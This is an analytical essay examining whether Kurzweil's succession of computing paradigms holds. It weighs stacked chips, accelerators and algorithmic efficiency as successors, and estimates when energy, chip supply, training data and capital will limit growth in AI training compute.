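| Nanotube circuits | Laboratory | Small experimental processors |
| Optical computing | Prototypes and niche products | Matrix multiplication |
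| Quantum computing | Niche service | Research |
| DNA computing | Laboratory | Small demonstrations |

### Nanotubes, light, DNA and qubits

Kurzweil wrote that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a human brain. By his estimate of the brain's speed, that is 2 × 10^22 calculations per second, or 400,000 times the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, but Rubin has about 24 million times as many. One obstacle is that some nanotubes conduct like metal wires, so a transistor made from them never switches off.

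Light carries data between computers with little loss, and large data centres depend on it. Calculating with light is harder because one beam doesn't easily switch another. Optical processors therefore convert signals to and from electrical form for much of the work, which uses up part of the energy they save.

Quantum and DNA computers don't compete with ordinary computers on Kurzweil's measure. A quantum computer needs far fewer steps for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, but it is much slower at ordinary arithmetic. Google's Willow chip of 2024 has 105 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. DNA computing can test many routes at once, but every step is a chemical procedure. When the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA strands to find a route through seven points in 1994, it took about a week of laboratory work.

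### Where stacking succeeded

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with vertical connections running through them. It sits beside the processor in the same package. Each channel carries about 15 times as much data per second as a standard memory module, and each access takes about a quarter of the energy. The processor still waits just as long for the first piece of data, so HBM helps programs that read large blocks in a predictable order, as neural networks do. Google's TPU v2 had 16 gigabytes of HBM, and the v7 has 192.

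SK Hynix began mass shipments of 12-layer stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, to Nvidia at the end of June 2026, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). By then, the company was already sending customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, according to *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers* (Chen, 2026).

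Memory stacks do not always get taller with each new product. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two companies plan to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for its Rubin Ultra chip. An eight-layer stack holds a third less than a twelve-layer stack of the same memory chips. Heat is a problem even in memory. 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 발열 잡는 'iHBM' 공급망 협의 착수…HBM 선두 수성 승부수* that SK Hynix was discussing iHBM, a design that runs cooler, with its suppliers in October 2026.

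Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, comes closest to what Kurzweil expected. Its cells had become too small to shrink reliably, so manufacturers began stacking them in three dimensions. They deposit alternating films over the whole wafer and then etch narrow holes through many of them at once. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer, so one patterning step serves many layers and the cost per bit falls. Samsung began with 24 layers in 2013, and SK Hynix passed 300 in 2024, a doubling about every three years. But flash only stores data, so it contributes little to calculations per dollar.

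Manufacturers also bond finished pieces of silicon, called chiplets, on top of one another. In 2022 AMD began selling a desktop processor with an extra layer of cache above the existing cache. In 2024 it moved the extra layer underneath to bring the cores, which produce most of the heat, closer to the cooler. This kind of stacking makes room for more cache even though cache cells shrink poorly, but the cores still occupy one layer.

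### Why logic stays nearly flat

A chip loses most of its heat through one face. If N layers of logic share that face and each uses as much power as a flat chip, the heat per unit of area is N times as high. To keep it at the flat chip's level, designers have to cut each layer's power by a factor of N.

In the best case, designers keep a stack of N layers within the power budget of one layer by lowering voltage and clock speed together. Power then falls with the cube of speed, so each layer runs at N^(−1/3) of full speed and the stack does N^(2/3) times the work of one layer, or four times the work for eight layers. But the voltage is already close to the lowest at which transistors switch quickly. If it can't fall at all, each layer has to run at 1/N of full speed, and the whole stack does no more work than one layer. Better cooling and shorter wires ease this constraint but don't remove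 it.

The layers farthest from the cooler also get hottest, because their heat has to pass through all the others. Suppose each layer gives off heat q and each boundary between layers has thermal resistance r. The temperature difference across the stack is then

q · r · N(N − 1)/2

This is 1 unit for two layers, 28 for eight and 66 for twelve. Memory tolerates stacking better because only a small part of it is active at any moment, so q is low.

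Manufacturing is the other obstacle. Good silicon transistors usually require steps at around 1,000 °C, but the copper wiring of a finished layer tolerates only about 400 °C, so engineers cannot build a second layer on top of the first in the same way. Bonding separately made layers avoids the heat, but each bond adds a chance of failure. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of surviving, 89% of the stacks work, but if the chance is 95%, only 54% do.

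Cost matters more for Kurzweil's argument. Shrinking transistors fit more of them on a wafer for a moderate increase in cost. Adding a second layer of logic roughly doubles the number of transistors, but it also roughly doubles the cost because the layer needs its own patterning steps. Unlike layered flash, stacked logic therefore does little to lower the price of a calculation, even where engineers can cool it.

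### Are accelerators the sixth paradigm?

Stacked logic did not take over, so some of Kurzweil's defenders count GPUs and other accelerators as the new paradigm. The best argument for this is that the integrated circuit, which Kurzweil counted as a paradigm, also kept the existing transistor. Specialisation also made Nvidia's chips about 800 times as fast between 2012 and 2024, or 25 times as fast at constant numerical precision.

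But the integrated circuit was a new way to manufacture computers, whereas accelerators are made on the same production lines as ordinary processors. In 2001, Kurzweil listed parallel processing among the innovations in computer design that add to progress in chips, rather than as a paradigm of its own. At constant precision, the gain also falls short of the 100-fold threshold proposed earlier for a new paradigm.

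Accelerators are therefore better described as a more efficient use of the fifth paradigm than as a new one. This affects the forecast because a new paradigm would bring a new ceiling, while accelerators are still subject to the heat limits of silicon transistors.

### Software as a successor

Better software needs fewer calculations to get the same result. Researchers call a new method f times as efficient as an old one if the old one needs f times as much training compute to reach the same performance.

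Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. In a much-cited analysis of language models, Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at four- to eightfold a year, using the Llama models to set its scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The table also includes two experimental studies, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

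| Source | Basis | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with methods and data of 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, scaled with Llama models | 4- to 8-fold |
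| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Most efficient models of 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Even the lowest rate in the table exceeds the 49% a year by which AI chips improve per dollar. If software progress cuts the compute needed to a third in one year, the gain equals 2.8 years of hardware improvement.

One reason for the disagreement is that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a roughly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. Improvements that all developers shared contributed a factor of 7.5 over the same period. But the compute required to reach modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold.

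Developers can use distillation to train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Users benefit from these savings, but someone must first pay to train the large model.

Much of the gain also comes from data. Patel and Han trained models with every combination of publicly known methods and public text collections from different years, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10^19 calculations per model, and they suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models. They add that better designs may have helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency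 doesn't capture.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older versions. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main earlier design for language. It was actually 7.9 times as efficient, because the improvements overlapped.

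They then compared the two designs at different sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. A short calculation shows why. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Suppose that, above a floor that neither design can pass, loss falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. The old design then needs more compute by a factor

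f(C) ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if a and b are equal, but if b is larger, the gain grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows by about 63% a year. This implies that the advantage rises with roughly the 0.35 power of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply it by about five.

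Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the "Chinchilla" rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion accounts for a further factor of 3.7. All the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose benefit grows with compute, account for 88% of the progress. At small scale, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

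The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. Efficiency measured against an older baseline can therefore keep rising exponentially long after the last useful invention.

If this is right, software is a poor candidate for the next paradigm, because it would slow down with the hardware it was supposed to replace. But the evidence has a large gap, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

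Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale inflates the figures but expects the effect to be small for measurements over short periods. In one of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 calculations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The older methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 calculations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson's argument depends on how companies measure their progress. He has to guess how they do this, so he asks them to publish the data.

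Recent results from OpenAI suggest that progress in training has sped up, but they don't identify the cause. The company published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. Their chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs.

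### Could software progress sustain itself?

Kurzweil's feedback model had no measurement of how much harder discoveries become as knowledge grows. Tadepalli (2026) estimates this for AI software in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

In his model, research makes AI more efficient, which is like hiring more automated researchers, and more capable, so it can take over more kinds of research tasks. The parameter r is the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Otherwise, each round of progress adds less research than the next round requires. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit progress,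 while improving only capability spreads the fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's best estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, because published estimates differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop the acceleration. The data don't yet show whether software could replace hardware as the source of exponential growth.

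### The falling price of a benchmark score

The price users pay for a given ability is easier to observe than efficiency. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen 13-fold a year, halving about every three months. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents.

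This cost halves about six times as often as the price of computing. Taking out a 49% yearly improvement in hardware leaves an almost ninefold yearly decline, which reflects better software but also smaller profit margins and fuller use of each chip. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, five- to tenfold a year. Its researchers also counted only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and removed the fall in hardware prices. That left a decline of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

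Benchmark prices may also understate the technology's cost. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss and investors cover the difference. Another pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, whose cost probably falls more slowly.

The price of a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. On a logarithmic chart, the price of each ability flattens with age while the prices of newer abilities begin to fall steeply. This resembles Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, but the cost of training the best model has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

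### Can the many-paradigms reply fail?

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional circuits would be the next paradigm. His defenders could also name accelerators and algorithms as successors, but only in hindsight. If any improvement counts as a new paradigm, the reply to the S-curve objection cannot be proved wrong, because something in computing is always improving.

Kurzweil's defenders can answer that it doesn't matter what counts as a new paradigm, because his measure was always price-performance. He did choose speed per unit cost over transistor counts in 2001. This reply fails if the growth rate of price-performance doesn't hold.

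But this answer gives up the explanation, since paradigms were supposed to be why growth would survive the limits of each technology. If they play no part in the test, only a trend line remains, and Modis's complaint that a good fit gives no reason to expect the trend to last applies in full.

The answer also excludes software, because software changes how many calculations a task needs, not how many a dollar buys. A defender who wants to include algorithms must measure ability per dollar instead. That measure is rising 13-fold a year, compared with the 2.2-fold that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2026. However, the record covers only about five years and mostly a single family of methods, so it cannot yet show whether growth survives a change of paradigm.

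## How near are the limits set by energy, data and capital?

Developers don't have to wait for a new paradigm to get more training compute, because they can also spend more. They have been raising it about fivefold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.5-fold. Growth at that pace soon uses up even a large reserve. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year and can still grow by a factor H before it meets a limit, the headroom lasts

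ln H / ln g years

| Headroom, H | Years at 4-fold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 10 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 15 | 34 |

If growth is fourfold a year, estimating a limit ten times too low changes the predicted date of reaching it by only 1.7 years. Kurzweil used the same arithmetic to argue that a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly change his dates. The arithmetic also means that fast growth reaches even distant limits soon.

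The rule assumes that growth continues at its full rate until it reaches the limit. If growth is logistic, the exponential that fits its early phase reaches the ceiling when the logistic curve is only at its midpoint, so the rule gives the date of the inflection point.

### The least energy a calculation can take

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

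E = kT · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one, so its entropy falls by k · ln 2. The surroundings have to take up at least that much entropy as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit calculations a second without sparsity, at a rated 2,300 watts. Each calculation therefore uses 6.6 × 10^−14 joules, enough to erase about 23 million bits at Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Even if each calculation had to erase a thousand bits, Rubin would still use about 23,000 times the minimum energy. The reversible logic that Kurzweil relies on erases hardly any bits, so it could in principle use even less energy than that minimum.

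Ordinary silicon can't get close to Landauer's limit, because its switches have to withstand thermal noise. The chance that noise flips a switch protected by an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier equal to Landauer's limit, kT · ln 2, the switch would be wrong half the time. To make only one error in 10^20 steps, it needs a barrier of 46 kT, or 66 times the limit. Wires take far more energy. One micrometre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads, and charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 34,000 times Landauer's limit.

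In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the energy used by switching, wires and leakage. They estimated that silicon can perform at most about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit calculations per joule. Rubin performs 1.5 × 10^13, so by their estimate efficiency could still improve about 300-fold. That figure depends on assumptions about how short the wires can get, and it could easily be off by a factor of several.

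If chips became 28% more efficient each year, the average since 2010 at constant precision, 300-fold headroom would last 23 years. At the pace of Nvidia's 1,250-fold gain in 12 years, much of which came from using lower-precision numbers, it would last ten. Silicon efficiency therefore has a limit, but AI developers will reach another limit first, because they get most of their growth by using more power.

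### Power for one training run

The compute of a training run is a product:

compute = power × calculations per joule × duration

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the power a future training run would need, using Meta's Llama 3.1 as a baseline. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run drew 27 megawatts and performed 4 × 10^25 calculations in total. On the historical trend, a run would be 5,000 times larger by 2030, at 2 × 10^29 calculations. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving a 200-fold increase, to about 6 gigawatts.

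Longer runs are the most doubtful of these savings. Training runs used to lengthen by 26% to 50% a year, but Epoch AI later expected 10% to 20%, because developers can't adopt better methods during a run that lasts many months. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

### Electricity for all data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. It projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is 16% growth a year. Even the 2030 figure would be only about 3% of the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours the world generates each year.

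The IEA's projection nevertheless implies a slowdown for AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power drawn by AI chips worldwide at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. If AI drew 20 gigawatts in 2025 and gets all of the projected increase of 59 gigawatts, its power use will quadruple in five years, growing 32% a year. With efficiency gains of 28% a year, AI computing power would grow 1.7-fold a year, or 2.4-fold with the faster gains from shorter numbers. The capacity that chip makers add annually is now growing 2.5-fold a year. The projection is based on present policies, though, which governments can change.

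Money alone doesn't remove the shortage quickly. A gas power station costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captures its carbon, while the H100 chips that a kilowatt supplies cost about $17,000. AI companies can easily afford the power stations, but they have to wait for them, and longer still for the grid. Epoch AI's study gives these times for the United States:

| What a large site may need | Usual time |
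|---|---|
| New gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Delivery of transformers | Up to 2 years |
| New power station above 3 gigawatts | About 5 years |
| Permission to connect a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years |
| New transmission line | About 10 years |

Some companies avoid the queue for grid connections by building next to a power station or generating their own electricity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centres' demand for electricity surged that year even as the bottlenecks tightened. The power capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI puts the capacity of one recent record holder, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1.1 gigawatts. If capacity kept doubling at that pace, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts less than two years after New Carlisle's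 record.

### Packaging and memory

The main constraints on AI chip production in 2024 were shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the packaging that joins it to the processor, rather than a lack of factories to make the silicon. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of its capacity on the relevant production line to make the 2 million H100s projected for that year. It planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026.

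Memory has remained scarce. Part of the growth in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from converting production lines for ordinary memory, so a shortage of either spreads to the other. Three companies supply most of the world's main memory, and the investment bank Jefferies says tight supply has given them unprecedented power over prices (*AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026).

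New factories can relieve these shortages in a few years, but the supply of advanced wafers would take longer to expand. Epoch AI calculated that if TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips until 2030, developers could have about ten times as much compute as in its main projection. If compute grew fourfold a year, that tenfold increase would cover 1.7 years of growth. After that, output would depend on new silicon factories, and Epoch AI expected advanced wafer production to grow by only 5% to 20% a year.

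Chip supply can still jump in the short run. Shipments of Google's TPUs by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That quarterly total matches the computing power of all the H100s projected for 2024.

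### How much human text is left?

The data limit follows from the Chinchilla rule of increasing model size and text in equal proportion. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. The rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, compute is 6 · N · D, and since N = D/20,

compute = 0.3 · D²

Fourfold compute therefore needs only twice as much text, so 30 times more text would support 900 times more compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, while the largest known training set has 15 trillion. Using all of it would allow a training run of about 8 × 10^28 calculations, a size that runs would reach in about five years. The stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens or, with private data, as large as 3,000 trillion.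 By the formula, the larger stock would support 900 times as much compute as the smaller one, but training would exhaust it only five years later.

Forecasters have already once postponed the date when they expect training text to run out. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text, such as books and news, before 2026. Their 2024 update covered all public human text and gave a range of 2026 to 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work as well as edited text. They had first estimated the limit of one method, training on edited text, much as engineers had when they thought chip features couldn't shrink below a micron.

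The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counts each image or second as 22 tokens, which adds a little over 400 trillion tokens and nearly doubles the stock. But its plausible range is 2 to 290 tokens per image, so the addition could be from 40 trillion to almost 6,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also doubts how much a model can learn about reasoning from pictures.

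By 2026 developers were using compute to generate much of their training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the previous year the later stages of training, often built on such tasks, began to match and overtake training on general text as the largest use of compute. It concludes that scarce data will slow progress but not block it if developers can scale up data production along with compute.

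The data limit then becomes a need for more compute. Epoch AI estimated that producing good synthetic text would take about as much compute as training on it. That would double the total compute needed, using up half a year of fourfold annual growth. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, is a less favourable case. Its developer, DeepMind, used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training, and a factor of 100 uses up 3.3 years of growth.

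Generated data works best in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Elsewhere, models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output get worse. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already acquired from human text. If so, the supply of human text still matters. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that no human text contained, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. These results are evidence against the strongest form of that claim, but they come from the field where checking is easiest.

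Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's contributors, suggests that the kind of data, and not just the amount, could limit progress. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, however many, would probably never arrive at relativity, because it would lack the concepts. If today's models also depend on human concepts, they will need experiments to find new ones, and faster chips can't speed up experiments much.

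### Who pays for the chips?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year. About three quarters of the largest cloud companies' investment goes to AI, according to an estimate in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). The longer series below comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

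| Year | Investment, billions of dollars | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | 1,200 | +9% |

On a chart, these figures form an S-curve that levels off near $1.2 trillion, but the whole flat part is forecast. Analysts have a poor record on such forecasts. According to The Next Web (2026), their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January of that year to $730 billion in July, so the January figure was about a third below the July figure.

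The share of the economy spent on computing is a more reliable guide. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, twice its level before the AI boom. If this investment grew 70% a year while GDP grew 5%, it would reach about 10% of GDP in four years and exceed GDP in nine. Moore used a similar calculation to show that chip revenue could not keep growing at its old rate.

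The companies' own income is a nearer limit. Epoch AI found that investment by five large cloud companies was growing about 70% a year and the cash from their operations about 23%, so investment would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would reach it only in 2028. If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover 28% of investment one year after the crossover and 48% after two. The shift to outside money has begun. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) describes leasing as a third source of money.

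Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for this purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The larger part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Similar loans of about $15 billion pay for the buildings, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

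When Anthropic announced its data-centre plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, less than a fifth of the nearly $50 billion that lenders later provided. By May 2026, annualized revenue was above $47 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. Its case is persuasive for the next few years, but the loan guarantors also sell the equipment. If demand for AI fell, they would lose sales and have to cover other companies' defaults at the same time.

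The Information argues that capital is now the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the total capital needed by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. Its panel consisted of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out AI chips. These companies can't borrow as cheaply as Google, so money probably limits them before it limits the industry.

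### Why spending has to slow

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in training compute into two factors. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year and investment about 2.5-fold, so training compute grows roughly fourfold a year. Once investment can grow no faster than the economy, at a few per cent a year, training compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year, mostly from better hardware. Better algorithms would still increase what each calculation achieves, unless their gains depend on scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

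AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster. Epoch AI's 2024 study points out that the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could replace much of it would justify trillions in investment. It also notes that standard economic models predict growth at least ten times as fast if AI does most human work. But even that would not sustain the present fourfold annual growth in training compute. If the economy grew 30% a year instead of 3%, and investment kept a constant share of it, training compute would grow about twofold a year (1.5 × 1.3). Fourfold growth would also require much faster progress in hardware.

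The cost of a single training run gives a rough date for when capital could become a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the most expensive runs at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If the cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as it has recently, it would reach $100 billion in about four years and $1 trillion in six. Worldwide AI investment is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

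### The 2024 forecast so far

Epoch AI's study estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030, given that companies share the supply and need some of it to serve customers. The last column below applies the headroom rule, starting from the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. That run trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used 5 × 10^26 calculations.

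| Limit | Largest run by 2030, calculations | Years of fourfold growth after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 2.2 to 4.6 |
| Power at several linked sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2.7 to 6.0 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 3.8 to 6.6 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3.5 to 9.3 |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6.3 to 8.8 |
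| All limits together, central estimate | 2 × 10^29 | 4.3 |

The delays in the fifth row arise because a model has to finish one batch of text before it can use what it learned on the next. Within a batch, the layers of the network also work one after another, and each layer needs at least about 110 microseconds per batch on eight linked chips. Adding more chips doesn't shorten that time. Linking distant sites adds an unavoidable delay. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel once around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update of the model takes two circuits, so there is time for about 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, that allows a training run of 6 × 10^31 calculations. The limit is fixed only for a given batch size, and researchers don't know how large batches can become.

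Training runs have so far matched or exceeded the forecast. Its trend put the largest run in July 2025 at about 1.8 × 10^26 calculations, and Grok 4 used almost three times as many. The trend gives about 1.3 × 10^27 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's summary includes no run of that size, but developers seldom publish how many calculations they use. They do have enough chips for a run that large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these could perform 10^28 calculations in half a year, if OpenAI used them for nothing else.

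The study projected that the number of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would be 44% faster, so computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate since 2024 is 2.5-fold. Its assumptions about power look too cautious. They implied that AI in the United States would use about 8 gigawatts by mid-2026, but AI chips worldwide drew tens of gigawatts, and five American companies owned about 71% of the computing power. The study also suggested that investors would continue if a new model earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed that rate of revenue, though across all their products. None of this proves that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations will be possible in 2030, since most of the required growth is still to come.

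### Which limit comes first?

Training compute is the product of the computing power a dollar buys, total spending on chips, the share of those chips that one run gets, and how long the run lasts. Each factor can level off separately, so according to the theorem of Ge and colleagues, the product's growth rate falls in steps. The first steps may already be near.

The length of training runs is growing more slowly. The share of the world's AI compute that they can use is also limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of that compute in 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in three years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the total. A single run starts from a much smaller share and could keep its pace for longer, but only by taking chips away from customers and experiments.

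The total has also grown more slowly since its surge in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived.

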